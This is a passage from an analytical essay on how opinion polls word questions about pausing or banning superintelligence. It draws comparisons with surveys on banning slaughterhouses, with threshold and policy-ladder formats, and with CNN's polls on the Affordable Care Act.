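Respondents may also have had different people or institutions in mind as the judges of safety. The Future of Life Institute describes the result as a consensus against development until there is "scientific agreement" on safety. Bryson Gillette's wording of the answer option requires confirmation without specifying who must give it. On a separate question about who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents chose international scientific organizations most often, followed closely by national regulators. But those who scored worst on the quiz about AI's abilities most often chose the technology companies.

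About one in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, and this answer was most common among people "not bought in." Respondents who trust nobody to provide confirmation may effectively mean "never" when they answer "only after confirmation."

In the published results, 49% of respondents expected superhuman AI within five years, 67% thought that companies would develop it, and 23% thought that something would prevent it. The results do not include a forecast of whether anyone will show it to be safe, so readers cannot tell whether the 34% were thinking of a delay of two years or fifty.

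The 64% who supported an immediate pause in the institute's list of approaches are not necessarily the same people, and that item covered "advanced AI" in general. At least 28% of respondents must belong to both groups, but more than a third of each group could be outside the other.

### The wording of the October 2025 statement

The institute published the survey alongside the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which it also organized. The statement's signers included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and five Nobel laureates. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted before there was broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in."

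A few months later, the poll *AI Principles* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters whether they agreed with a similar statement, in which the prohibition lasts until there is broad scientific consensus that development "can be done safely and controllably, with strong public support."

| | Survey answer | October 2025 statement | *AI Principles* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must show | It can be controlled and made safe | It will be done safely and controllably | It can be done safely and controllably |
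| Standard | Confirmation | Broad consensus and strong buy-in | Broad consensus and strong support |
| Judge | Missing | Scientists and the public | Scientists and probably the public |
| Once the condition is met | Development may go ahead | Left open | The prohibition ends |

A researcher might think that a careful team could build superintelligence safely, but that companies racing each other won't. She would consider the condition met under the survey's wording, which uses "can", but not under the statement's, which uses "will".

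The phrase "not lifted before" in the statement sets a minimum condition for ending the prohibition, so supporters of a permanent ban can sign it without contradicting themselves. The sentence in *AI Principles* uses "until", which suggests that the prohibition ends once the condition is met. Some supporters of a permanent ban might therefore sign the statement but disagree with that sentence.

Transformer, whose publisher receives donations from the Future of Life Institute, wrote that the public broadly agreed with the signers. That is fair for the first condition, which 64% of respondents could accept, but no survey answer corresponded to the second, public buy-in. In the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, executive director Anthony Aguirre said that the institute had asked people about the race to superintelligence and that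 they found it unacceptable. The survey supports this for development under present conditions, but a third of respondents would accept superhuman AI later.

In *AI Principles*, 69% agreed with the sentence on superintelligence, 9% disagreed and 24% were not sure (the figures exceed 100% because of rounding). The sentence is *double-barreled*: it combines two questions but allows only one answer. A respondent who wants scientists alone to decide, or voters alone, cannot say so. The wording is also ambiguous, since "with strong public support" could describe the development, the consensus or the prohibition.

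Between 13% and 18% of respondents were not sure about each of the four neighboring statements on human control of AI. The share was higher for this statement, which may be because its wording is complicated or because respondents knew less about superintelligence. A split-ballot experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning respondents to versions with the scientific condition, the public one, both or neither.

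### Ignoring or rejecting the condition

Some respondents will answer only part of a conditional question, just as many overlooked the word "ban" when YouGov put it only at the top of a list. A respondent who skips "until it is proven safe" is answering a question about a permanent ban. One who notices mainly the word "safe" is answering a question about whether AI should be safe, and hardly anyone will say no. The first mistake should usually lower support and the second should raise it, so the total can look reasonable even if many people misread the question.

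Other respondents understand the condition but don't accept it. Suppose a pollster asks, "If scientists proved that superintelligence was safe, should companies be allowed to build it?" and 30% say no. Some may oppose even a safe superintelligence, for example because it would make human work pointless. Others may mean that they would not believe the proof. If 20 of the 30 percentage points come from disbelief, only 10% of the public opposes a safe superintelligence, and the poll overstates this group threefold. Offering "I would not believe such a finding" as a separate answer would let the pollster count these people separately.

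Respondents can also accept a question as written without thinking about what they would have to give up under the policy. The best-documented example comes from surveys about meat.

### The surveys on banning slaughterhouses

In October 2017, the Sentience Institute, which also runs the AIMS survey on AI, asked 1,094 American adults about animal farming. Anthis (2017), in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017*, reported that among those with an opinion, 47.4% agreed with the statement "I support a ban on slaughterhouses," 48.9% supported a ban on factory farming, and 32.5% supported a ban on all animal farming. When people with no opinion are included, support for the three bans was about 43%, 42% and 30%, respectively.

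The result surprised even the institute, which had recorded its predictions in advance. It had been 80% confident that between 15% and 42% of respondents would agree with the slaughterhouse ban. In the same survey, 97.5% agreed that eating meat is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to do. Nearly everyone who supported the ban must therefore have agreed with a principle that seems to rule it out.

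The survey's format may have encouraged agreement. Respondents rated statements on a six-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree," with "no opinion" as a separate answer. Everyone saw the statements in the same order, and before reaching the bans they had considered whether people should eat fewer animal products, whether the food industry's use of animals made them uncomfortable and whether farmed animals feel pain as humans do. Anthis explains that the team kept a fixed order and reversed the wording of few statements to avoid confusing people, but was unsure about both decisions.

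Norwood and Murray (2018), two researchers at Oklahoma State University, thought the result "frankly seemed outrageous," since more than 90% of Americans regularly eat meat. They repeated the questions almost exactly in an online survey of at least 1,000 people, published in *Food Demand Survey*, and 47% agreed with banning slaughterhouses.

Norwood and Murray then asked those who agreed whether they had known that they would not be able to eat meat without slaughterhouses. About 27% said no. If all of these people would have opposed the ban, support falls from 47% to 34% ($0.47 \times 0.73$). Norwood and Murray considered even this too high because of the questions that came first. People may also have claimed to understand the statement to avoid embarrassment.

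In 2022, Rethink Priorities tried a different format in *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*. Respondents read that some members of Congress wanted to make slaughterhouses illegal, along with a short definition of a slaughterhouse. They also read that supporters believe killing animals is wrong and can never be humane, while opponents believe that people have a right to eat meat and that current practices are humane and keep meat affordable. Respondents then chose "support," "oppose" or "don't know."

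The first survey, in July, had 700 respondents from Prolific. A random half also had to explain their answers. The second survey asked all 2,698 respondents to explain theirs.

| Survey | Format | Support for banning slaughterhouses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthis, 2017 | Agree/disagree | 43% |
| Norwood and Murray, 2018 | Agree/disagree | 47% |
| Same, without those unaware of the effect on meat | Agree/disagree, then follow-up | 34% |
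| Rethink Priorities, July 2022 | Definition and arguments | 20% (11–35%) |
| Rethink Priorities, July 2022 | Same, with explanation | 8% (4–14%) |
| Rethink Priorities, August–September 2022 | Same, with explanation | 16% (13–19%) |

The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals. In the largest survey, 68% opposed the ban.

Asking for an explanation seems to have cut support from 20% to 8%, but the evidence is weak. The unweighted figures are 16.5% and 11.5%, and the margin of error on that 5-point difference is also about 5 points. The larger drop, from more than 40% to 16%, comes from comparing separate surveys. None of the 2022 respondents saw the original statement. The answer scale, the arguments, the sample and the year all changed along with the definition, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from understanding the consequences.

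Britton and Norwood (2022), in *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?*, ran a better test of that point. Their 2019 survey of 2,354 people randomly showed respondents either the original statement about slaughterhouses or "I support a ban on slaughterhouses and will stop eating meat." Other items had similar additions, including one about higher food prices. The additions significantly reduced agreement, but the paper reports the effect as a model coefficient, which doesn't translate directly into percentage points.

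However, the longer statement is double-barreled. A person might vote for a ban on slaughterhouses but not plan to give up meat before it passes. She would agree with the first half and reject the second, so part of the drop may come from adding a personal promise to a political opinion. The wording "A ban on slaughterhouses, which would end the sale of most meat" would have tested the consequence alone.

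Britton and Norwood also varied the order of the questions because they suspected earlier ones had reminded people of their ideals. They found only small effects, so question order probably explains little of the original result.

Repeating the original survey could not have settled any of this. A *direct replication* repeats the same procedure and shows whether the result was a fluke. A *conceptual replication* tests the same idea with a different procedure and can show whether the question measured what researchers thought it did. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2025* (Anthis and Ladak, 2026) reports that the Sentience Institute has repeated its survey five times since 2017, most recently in 2025. In two of the later waves, 49.1% and 44.8% of people with an opinion supported banning slaughterhouses. The result is clearly stable, but a misleading question can give stable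 results. The list of items in Our World in Data's *Bans on factory farming and slaughterhouses* (2026) now includes the reversed statement "I oppose a ban on slaughterhouses," which can help measure acquiescence.

Eating meat doesn't prove that someone would vote against a ban, either. Rethink Priorities cites research on a "vote-buy gap," in which many people vote to ban a kind of egg that they buy. Real votes provide another check:

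- In November 2022, 48% of voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, supported a ban on new slaughterhouses within the city. The group behind it objected to having one nearby, not to slaughterhouses in general.
- In November 2024, more than 64% of voters in Denver rejected a ban on slaughterhouses in the city, as Food Processing's *Denver (Colo.), Sonoma County (Calif.) Voters Reject Bans on Slaughterhouses, 'Factory Farms'* (2024) reported on election night.
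- In Sonoma County, California, where farming is a large business, early results showed 85% against a ban on large animal farms, according to KQED's *Sonoma County Voters Reject Measure J in Support of Local Farming* (2024).
- Voters in Berkeley, which had no factory farms, passed a ban on them, as Sentient Media reported.

Support was highest where a ban would harm local people least, though the places also differ in their politics. Denver's vote, with up to 36% in favor, is closer to Norwood and Murray's corrected 34% than to Rethink Priorities' 16%. But Denver is more liberal than the country as a whole, it had only one slaughterhouse, and its residents could have bought meat produced elsewhere. For a national ban on slaughterhouses, 43% is almost certainly too high, but 16% may be too low.

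### Would support for an AI pause fall as far?

There are good reasons to expect some drop. The phrase "until it is proven safe" includes a benefit but no drawback, like the statement about slaughterhouses. The public also cares about what a pause might delay. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 67% called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 59% said the same about competing with other countries. An opposing campaign would bring up both. Some people who say yes may only want to express worry about AI, just as some people who agreed to ban slaughterhouses may have been expressing dislike of them.

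Several differences suggest a smaller drop. Nearly everyone who supported the slaughterhouse ban would have lost something they used every week. A halt to superintelligence would leave today's chatbots available, and 44% of respondents in the institute's survey had used AI tools minimally or not at all. Expressing sympathy for animals may also be more socially expected than supporting an AI pause.

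Respondents in the institute's survey had already rated the benefits and risks of superhuman AI, and 64% still said it should not be developed yet, or ever. In YouGov's small 2023 experiment, critics' arguments also barely changed support for a six-month pause. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey paired most policy options with the strongest objection to each, and voters still preferred safeguards to no rules. But they also preferred safeguards to a ban, so objections may matter more for the strictest policies.

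A drop of nearly two-thirds, like the one in the slaughterhouse surveys, therefore seems unlikely for a temporary pause. It is more plausible for a long pause with costs that people notice.

A pollster asking about an AI pause can't copy the slaughterhouse experiment exactly. Closing slaughterhouses would mean less meat, but people dispute whether a pause would let China get ahead. Stating that forecast as fact would bias the question, so the pollster should attribute it to opponents of the pause and include a reply from supporters.

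### Asking three questions instead of one

A pollster can separate the parts of a conditional question by naming the judge and then asking about the forecast and the two outcomes one at a time:

1. How likely is it that, within ten years, an independent scientific panel will conclude that companies can build superintelligence safely?
2. If the panel concludes this, what should the government do?
3. As long as the panel has not concluded this, what should the government do?

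The last two questions need the same answer options, such as "prohibit work on superintelligence," "allow work but require safety tests before release" and "allow it without new rules." The third question is about the present, so its answers show what people want today. Answers to the second separate people who want a permanent ban from those who would lift a ban, and answers to the first show how long they expect to wait.

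Imagine two towns, East and West, with 100 voters each. In both, 64 voters say yes to "no superintelligence until it is proven safe," and the other 36 want no new rules whatever happens. The three questions give very different pictures of the 64:

| Voters who say yes | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Allow work now, with tests before release | 44 | 4 |
| Prohibit work now, allow it if the panel finds it safe | 14 | 20 |
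| Prohibit work now and later | 6 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 64 |
| Average estimate of the chance of a favorable finding | 70% | 10% |

Most of the 64 in East take "proven safe" to mean that a system has passed its safety tests, so they see no need to stop work before then. A law to halt all work today is supported by 20 voters in East and 60 in West. If the panel declared superintelligence safe, only 6 voters in East would still want to prohibit it, compared with 40 in West. A poll with only the conditional question would show 64% support in both towns, and a legislator who relied on it would misjudge at least one town.

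The forecast matters even among people who answer the other two questions the same way. Among voters who would prohibit work now and allow it later, those who expect a finding soon may want to keep research teams together and fund safety work, while those who expect to wait decades may prefer a treaty designed to last.

Asking about the forecast first could make people more doubtful when they answer the policy questions, so the pollster should ask it first for a random half of respondents and last for the rest. The second question also needs an option for respondents who don't believe the panel. A voter who wants a permanent ban might consider a conditional one good but insufficient, or bad because it makes superintelligence seem inevitable. She would give the same three answers either way, so the pollster has to ask her directly whether the conditional ban would be better or worse than the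 present rules.

### Pauses triggered by test results

Some proposals reverse the order, so that development continues and a pause begins only if tests show that a system has dangerous abilities. In 2023, for example, Anthropic promised to pause if its technology got ahead of its safeguards. Such a pause should be popular, since it requires no sacrifice yet and few people want companies to build a system that has failed a safety test.

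Support can again come from people with opposite expectations. One respondent may say yes because she thinks the tests will never find anything, and another because he thinks they would stop development tomorrow. Suppose that continuing counts as 0 on the 0-to-10 strictness scale and a pause counts as 8. Someone who thinks the tests have a 5% chance of triggering the pause expects an average strictness of 0.4, while someone who thinks the chance is 90% expects 7.2. If both have an ideal point of 4, the first will find the policy too weak and the second will find it too strict, although they want the same amount of regulation and read the same question.

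The three questions work here with small changes. The pollster asks how likely government tests are to find a dangerous ability within two years, what should happen if they do, and what should happen if they don't. A respondent who would halt development even after a clean result finds the conditional pause insufficient or counterproductive, while one who would continue even after a bad result finds it too restrictive.

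A test can also be inconclusive. Development then continues under "pause if tests show danger" but stays halted under "no development until tests show safety." The two policies differ most when tests are poor, yet a pollster could describe either as a "conditional pause." Pollsters could find out which policy a respondent wants by asking what to do when experts can't tell whether a system is dangerous.

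The pause also needs a condition for ending, and respondents may disagree about that too. The pause might last weeks if developers can resume after fixing the specific problem, but it could be permanent if they must first prove the system safe. If a question mentions only the trigger, respondents have to guess which kind of pause they are supporting.

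## Threshold questions

A *threshold question* asks at what level a rule should start to apply. The level can be a chance of catastrophe, a capability such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, an amount of computing power, or a cost. SB 1047 used a training cost of $100 million. Scaling policies depend on capability levels, and a licensing law needs some cutoff to avoid covering every student project. Two people who both support "licensing for advanced AI" may have different cutoffs in mind, such as one that covers five companies and one that covers five thousand.

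Companies choose the levels in their own scaling policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these policies, gave one developer 0% for its process for deciding how much risk to tolerate. The evaluators found no evidence that the company had asked the public what risk was acceptable or asked regulators for guidance.

Threshold answers can also show why someone dislikes a policy. Suppose a law halts development when the estimated chance of catastrophe reaches 1%. A respondent who would accept a 10% chance finds the law too strict, and one who would accept at most 0.1% finds it too weak. A threshold question distinguishes these two opponents of the law, but it doesn't show whether the second would prefer the law to no law.

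### Four formats

A pollster can ask for a threshold in four ways:

- *Open number*: "What is the highest chance of catastrophe at which the government should let companies build superintelligence?"
- *Yes/no at a random level*: "Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1%. Should the government let companies build superintelligence?" Other respondents see 0.1% or 10%.
- *Yes/no with a follow-up*: the same question, then a higher level after a "yes" or a lower one after a "no."
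- *Ordered ladder*: respondents pick one step from a list that runs from the weakest policy to the strictest.

Most of the evidence on the first three problems comes from *contingent valuation*, in which economists ask people what they would pay for public goods that nobody sells, such as an unpolluted coast. The most a person would pay is also a threshold, so the same problems should arise when a pollster asks about risk.

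In *Elicitation and truncation effects in contingent valuation studies*, Bateman, Langford and colleagues (1995) compared the three formats at the Norfolk Broads, an English wetland at risk of flooding from the sea. In the summer of 1991, interviewers asked nearly 2,900 people there how much extra tax they would pay over the coming year to protect it. One group named an amount. The other group said yes or no to one of eight amounts between £1 and £500, which the researchers assigned at random. For this second group, the interviewers then doubled the amount after each "yes" or halved it after each "no," and finally asked for the most the person would pay.

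| Format | Average amount |
|---|---|
| Open number | £67 |
| Yes/no with follow-ups | £75 |
| Yes/no at a random amount | £140 |

The last two averages come from the same people. The £140 figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly £75 to £260 in a simpler version of the model. But most earlier comparisons also found higher averages for yes/no questions, and none found the reverse.

A few very large answers raised the average for the open question. The median was only £30, and removing the top 1% of answers lowered the average by almost 10%. Several of the highest bidders offered more than they spent in a year on all recreation and environmental causes. In a poll on AI risk, a few people who answer "50%" could raise the average in the same way, so the pollster should report the median.

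In the follow-up format, the final answer depended heavily on the first amount. According to the published equation, doubling the first amount raised the final answer by about 30%, and a person who started at £100 gave a final answer about 2.4 times that of a similar person who started at £10. Because the starting amounts were assigned at random, they must have caused the difference. This effect is called *anchoring*: people who are unsure of a number stay close to one they have just seen.

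Even with no earlier figure to influence the answer, the figure in a single yes/no question could do so. The curve fitted to the yes/no answers implies that about 22% of people would agree to pay £500, yet no more than 6% of those who got the open question named that much. Bateman and colleagues thought self-interest could explain the gap, because people may name a low amount in the hope that others will pay.

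Green, Jacowitz and colleagues (1998), in *Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods*, tested this explanation by also asking people to estimate facts. People have no financial reason to underestimate a fact, but yes/no questions still led to higher estimates than open-ended ones. The researchers concluded that anchoring was the likely cause.

### The 1993 panel and its critics

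After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to decide whether surveys could help put a price on environmental damage. It appointed a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. Another member was Howard Schuman, the sociologist who had studied the use of "forbid" and "allow" in survey questions.

Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, concluded that a careful survey could be a starting point for assessing damages in court. They advised against open-ended questions, since people rarely have to put a price on a public good and can name a huge sum to make a point without having to pay it. They preferred a yes/no vote on a stated tax, with a "no answer" option, a follow-up asking "Why?" and a reminder of what else the money could buy.

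The panel knew that this format also had problems. Some respondents may say yes because they think the interviewer wants them to, a form of acquiescence called *yea-saying*. Others may say no because they doubt that the plan would work or think the oil industry should pay. Similarly, someone may say no to a 1% risk from AI because they doubt that the risk is 1%.

The panel also worried about insensitivity to scale. In one study, people would pay as much on average to save 2,000 birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. Their answers may have expressed concern for birds in general. The study also described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%," so the programs may have seemed equally small. The panel would call a survey unreliable if its answers didn't vary adequately with the size of the damage. A poll on AI risk should have to pass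 the same test, because respondents may treat both 0.1% and 1% as "unlikely."

Other studies found problems with the single yes/no question, the panel's preferred format. Green and colleagues called it "highly vulnerable to anchoring." *Referendum contingent valuation estimates* showed that the result can also depend on which respondents happen to be assigned which amount.

The yes/no question is still the best of the three for AI risk because its errors are easier to detect. The pollster supplies a number, and the respondent only has to accept or reject it. A pollster who asks about several numbers can check whether the answers are consistent.

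### Tracing the acceptance curve

Let $T$ be the highest chance of catastrophe a respondent would accept. If she is consistent, she says yes to any level up to $T$ and no to anything higher. The share of people who say yes at level $x$ is therefore the share whose threshold is at least $x$:

$$S(x) = \Pr(T \ge x).$$

Each person answers at only one level, but random assignment makes the groups comparable, so their answers together trace the whole curve. Suppose a pollster asks 3,000 people whether the government should let companies build superintelligence, with 1,000 people at each level of risk:

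| Chance of catastrophe | Would allow it | What the drop from the previous level shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 40% have a threshold below 0.1% |
| 1% | 40% | 20% have one between 0.1% and 1% |
| 10% | 15% | 25% have one between 1% and 10% |

The remaining 15% would accept a risk of 10% or more. The median threshold is between 0.1% and 1%, or about 0.3% if the curve falls evenly on a logarithmic scale. The average could be from 1.8% to 17.7%, mainly because the thresholds of the last 15% could be anything from 10% to 100%. Parsons and Myers make the same point about prices, where the accuracy of an estimate depends on the share of people who say yes to the highest amounts.

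The curve also shows that a law halting development at a 1% risk would be too weak for at least 40% of people, who reject even a 0.1% risk, and too strict for the 15% who accept a 10% risk.

Yea-saying distorts the curve most at the high end. If one person in ten says yes regardless of the level, the three results become 64%, 46% and 23.5%, and the estimated median doubles to about 0.6%. Asking a random half of respondents whether the government should *stop* companies would reverse the direction of the error in that group.

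Anyone who accepts a 10% risk should also accept a 1% risk, so the share who accept should never rise as the risk increases. Suppose the pollster instead gets 48%, 52% and 57%. The 9-point rise is about twice the margin of error, so these answers can't simply reflect thresholds. People may have taken a higher figure as a hint that such risks are normal. Or they may have misread the verb. If 60% of respondents answer as though the question were whether to stop development, true shares of 60%, 40% and 15% would produce exactly these results. About as many people overlooked the word "ban" in YouGov's experiment with lists. If half misread the question, the result is 50% at every level, which looks like insensitivity to scale. Asking "Why?" afterward can help tell these explanations apart.

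A pollster could also ask everyone about all three levels and count the people who reject 1% but accept 10%. But respondents who see the levels side by side may adjust their answers to look consistent. The NOAA panel rejected a similar design because it would force people's answers to vary with scale without making them more realistic. A compromise is to draw the curve from each person's first answer and use the later ones only to count these reversals.

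### Showing very small probabilities

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends expected frequencies, such as "1 out of every 1,000," for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals. It warns against comparing "1 in 500" with "1 in 700," because some readers mistake the larger number for the larger risk. The three levels in the example should therefore read "1 in 1,000," "10 in 1,000" and "100 in 1,000," with the percentage beside each. The question should also state the period and define the catastrophe.

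The format matters even more when respondents supply the number. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw example probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the blank in "1 in X." Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

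In the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee wrote that the team was surprised by the size of the effect, but expected it to be weaker among experts, most of whom had already considered the subject. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. Either way, an open-ended question about acceptable risk could produce almost any number. A pollster who gives examples should include both common and rare risks.

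### What risk the public accepts

A 2025 survey asked 933 Australians about acceptable risk in several ways. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is 1 in 30 million per flight. But only half refused to accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If the other half accepted it, at least 44% of respondents wanted AI to be as safe as flying and also accepted a 1% risk of catastrophe, though 1% is 300,000 times 1 in 30 million.

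Respondents may have answered carefully. The second question offered enormous benefits, and the first didn't ask for a number. Few respondents would have known the risk per flight, so "as safe as flying" probably meant "very safe." A risk per flight also isn't comparable with a single risk to all of society. The survey is good evidence that Australians want AI to be much safer than experts think it is, but weak evidence for any particular threshold.

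The survey also asked how long people would wait for a safer technology. Eighty percent would support a 10-year delay to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a 50-year delay. Support evidently fell as the delay grew, so respondents paid some attention to its length. Asking a random half of respondents about a smaller reduction, from 5% to 4%, would show whether they also paid attention to the size of the reduction.

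Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what else could go wrong in the meantime. Denkenberger (2025), in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, gives the example of a person who thinks AI carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe if companies develop it now, and that other dangers add 0.1% a year. Waiting ten years adds 1 percentage point of risk from those other dangers, so she should want the delay only if it brings the risk from AI below 9%. By the same arithmetic, the Australians' 10-year delay reduces total risk if other dangers add less than 0.45% a year, and a 50-year delay reduces it if they add less than 0.09% a year. Two people with the same tolerance for risk can therefore disagree about a delay.

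*Quick polls on AGI doom* asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum, many of whom worry about risks from AI, to mark on a scale the probability of doom at which developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes unacceptable. The median answer was 1%, but only five to seven people answered. One commenter answered 80%, partly because they counted a peaceful loss of human control as doom and thought such a future could still have value. About four-fifths of the 21 people who defined "doom" didn't count loss of control. Another commenter rejected the question, arguing that a risk is monstrous whether it kills a million people on average or a billion. A pollster should offer "no risk is acceptable" as an answer, because otherwise people with this view have to skip the question or choose a number anyway.

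### A ladder with 21 steps

In August 2025, Denkenberger asked users of the same forum to place themselves on a ladder of AI policies. It started with subsidies for superintelligence everywhere and no regulation, reached neutrality at step 7, passed through scaling policies (8), SB 1047 (9), and various bans and pauses, and ended with never building AGI (21). The poll received 39 votes:

| Position | Share | Votes |
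|---|---|---|
| Accelerate AI in a safer US lab | 5% | 2 |
| Neutral | 5% | 2 |
| Some other regulation | 31% | 12 |
| Pause if a particular event happens | 21% | 8 |
| Pause now in some form | 26% | 10 |
| Never build AGI | 13% | 5 |

The voters chose to take part, so the shares are weak evidence of opinion in the wider movement, as Denkenberger acknowledged. The poll is more useful as a test of the ladder format. One choice from a ladder gives the respondent's ideal point directly if everyone agrees on the order of the steps. Denkenberger doubted that any order would make sense to everyone and told voters they might need to average. A vote for step 12, a ban on some autonomous code writing, could therefore come from someone who likes steps 8 and 16 and has no opinion on code.

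The groups in the table don't match the order of the ladder's steps either. Pauses that depend on an event are at steps 10, 14 and 17, with other regulations in between. If the ten votes for a pause now were at steps 18 to 20, the median vote could be anywhere from step 10 (a pause if AI greatly speeds up AI research) to step 17 (a pause if there is mass unemployment).

Some commenters' votes would be misleading without their explanations. One voted for moderate regulation, then noticed stricter steps they would support if the conditions attached to them were met. Another moved the slider to the maximum to stress how important it was to slow down, but did not want a total shutdown. A third found everything from about step 9 to step 15 acceptable, but could mark only one point.

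*Poll on De/Accelerating AI* put the same steps to about 30 users of LessWrong, a related forum, who voted on each one separately. If the steps form a single order, anyone who supports two of them should also support those in between. The results look different:

| Step | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Pause if AI greatly speeds up AI progress | Strong support |
| 13 | Ban AI agents | Near-zero support |
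| 14 | Pause after a major disaster | Strong support |
| 16 | Make progress very slow | Strong support |
| 17 | Pause if there is mass unemployment | Near-zero support |
| 18 | Pause now, globally | Strongest support |
| 19 | Pause now in one country | Near-zero support |
| 20 | Shut AI down for decades | Moderate support |
| 21 | Never build AGI | Strong opposition |

If 80% support step 16 and 80% support step 18, at least 60% support both, and those people should also support step 17. "Near-zero" probably means that votes for and against step 17 roughly canceled out. If so, some voters must have supported steps 16 and 18 but not 17, unless "strong support" was well below 80%.

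The ladder of policy options combines how strict a policy is with what triggers it and who has to obey it, so respondents had good reasons to depart from its order. Someone who fears extinction may see job losses as the wrong reason to stop, so a pause over unemployment is not a midpoint between heavy regulation and a global pause. A pause in one country is not simply stricter than a global one, because developers elsewhere could carry on.

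Voting on each step also lets someone who supports both SB 1047 and a global pause say so, whereas on the original ladder she has to pick one, which doesn't show what she thinks of the other. The LessWrong pollster thought that people were agreeing with steps they considered good, even if not sufficient. A pollster who wants a ladder should vary one feature at a time, such as the length of a pause, and ask a few pilot respondents to sort the steps before fixing their order.

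## Asking whether a policy goes too far or not far enough

A pollster who suspects that people oppose a policy for opposite reasons can ask which way they would change it. The pollster can ask only opponents a follow-up question about whether the policy goes too far or not far enough, or give everyone a three-way scale with "about right" as the middle answer. For questions about how much the government has done, the answers become "too much," "about the right amount" and "too little." American pollsters used both formats for years to ask about a law that had critics on both sides.

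### CNN's polls on the health-care law

The Affordable Care Act of 2010, or Obamacare, subsidized health insurance and required nearly all Americans to have it. CNN regularly asked adults whether they "generally favor or generally oppose" the law. It then asked opponents whether they opposed the law because "its approach toward health care is too liberal" or because "it is not liberal enough." In American politics, a more liberal approach to health care means a larger role for the government.

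Polling Report, a website that compiles poll questions and results, lists the answers from 2013 to 2015. The earlier figures come from Bernard's *Only 35 Percent Of Americans Oppose ACA As Too Liberal* (2013), Daily Kos (2010) and Talking Points Memo.

| CNN poll | Favor | Oppose, too liberal | Oppose, not liberal enough | All opponents | Favor or not liberal enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | 39% | 43% | 13% | 59% | 52% |
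| December 2010 | 43% | 37% | 13% | 54% | 56% |
| March 2011 | 37% | 43% | 13% | 59% | 50% |
| May 2013 | 43% | 35% | 16% | 54% | 59% |
| September 2013 | 38% | 39% | 11% | 57% | 49% |
| December 2013 | 35% | 43% | 15% | 62% | 50% |
| July 2014 | 40% | 38% | 17% | 59% | 57% |
| May 2015 | 43% | 37% | 15% | 55% | 58% |

(A few opponents gave another reason or none, so the two groups add up to slightly less than all opponents.)

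A majority opposed the law in all of these polls, but never more than 43% of adults opposed it as too liberal. Commentators who liked the law began to interpret the results differently. In March 2011, CNN reported in a headline that views of the law had not changed over time. Mother Jones (2011) preferred a headline by the journalist Dave Weigel, who wrote that most people favored the law or wished it were more liberal. This was a slight overstatement, since the two groups made up exactly 50%.

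Mother Jones (2013) restated a poll result on Obamacare, 43% in favor and 54% opposed, as 59% support and 35% opposition by counting opponents who wanted a more liberal law as supporters. Opposition reached 62% in December 2013, after the law's insurance website failed at launch, but Washington Monthly's *Most People Either Support Obamacare or Think It Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2013) pointed out that 50% still wanted this law or a more liberal one.

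The follow-up question improved on the headline figure. Health Care Polls (2010), a blog that tracked these surveys, noted that conservative opponents would presumably be more eager to vote out Democrats in Congress than liberal opponents, who might come to accept the law.

But Mother Jones had no good basis for counting all the liberal opponents as supporters, because CNN didn't ask them whether they would rather have this law or none. Two people who wanted a single public insurance plan could both have answered "not liberal enough," even if one thought the law was a step toward that plan and the other thought it would keep private insurers in business for another generation.

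Later polls suggest many of these opponents preferred the law to nothing. In early 2017, Republicans controlled Congress and were trying to repeal it, so having no law became a real possibility. According to Polling Report, approval in Gallup's polls rose from 42% in November 2016 to 55% the following April. Support also rose in polls by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health-policy research organization, from 43% in December 2016 to 52% in August 2017. Some people who had compared the law with what they wanted may have started comparing it with repeal. Others may have been reacting against the new president, and no pollster in this series reinterviewed the liberal opponents to find out.

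### Asking opponents or asking everyone

The follow-up also misses people who favor a law and think it should go further. Other pollsters asked everyone the question about the health-care law, and far more people said it did not go far enough. The results below are from Polling Report's pages for 2011 and 2013.

| Poll | Who got the question | Too far | Not far enough | About right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
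| ABC News/Washington Post, January 2011 | Opponents | 35% | 13% | Not offered |
| Politico Battleground, May 2011 | Everyone | 46% | 26% | 21% |
| Kaiser, September 2013 | Opponents | 33% | 7% | Not offered |
| CBS News, early October 2013 | Everyone | 43% | 20% | 31% |

All the percentages are shares of the whole sample. If the polls are comparable, between half and two-thirds of the people who wanted the law to go further did not say they opposed it. They were presumably comparing it with the status quo, so pollsters who asked only opponents the follow-up question would miss them. The estimate is rough, because the share saying "too far" was also about 10 points higher when pollsters asked everyone the question. In Kaiser's poll, 17% had no overall opinion of the law, and some people without an opinion probably picked a side when a pollster offered the three-way scale.

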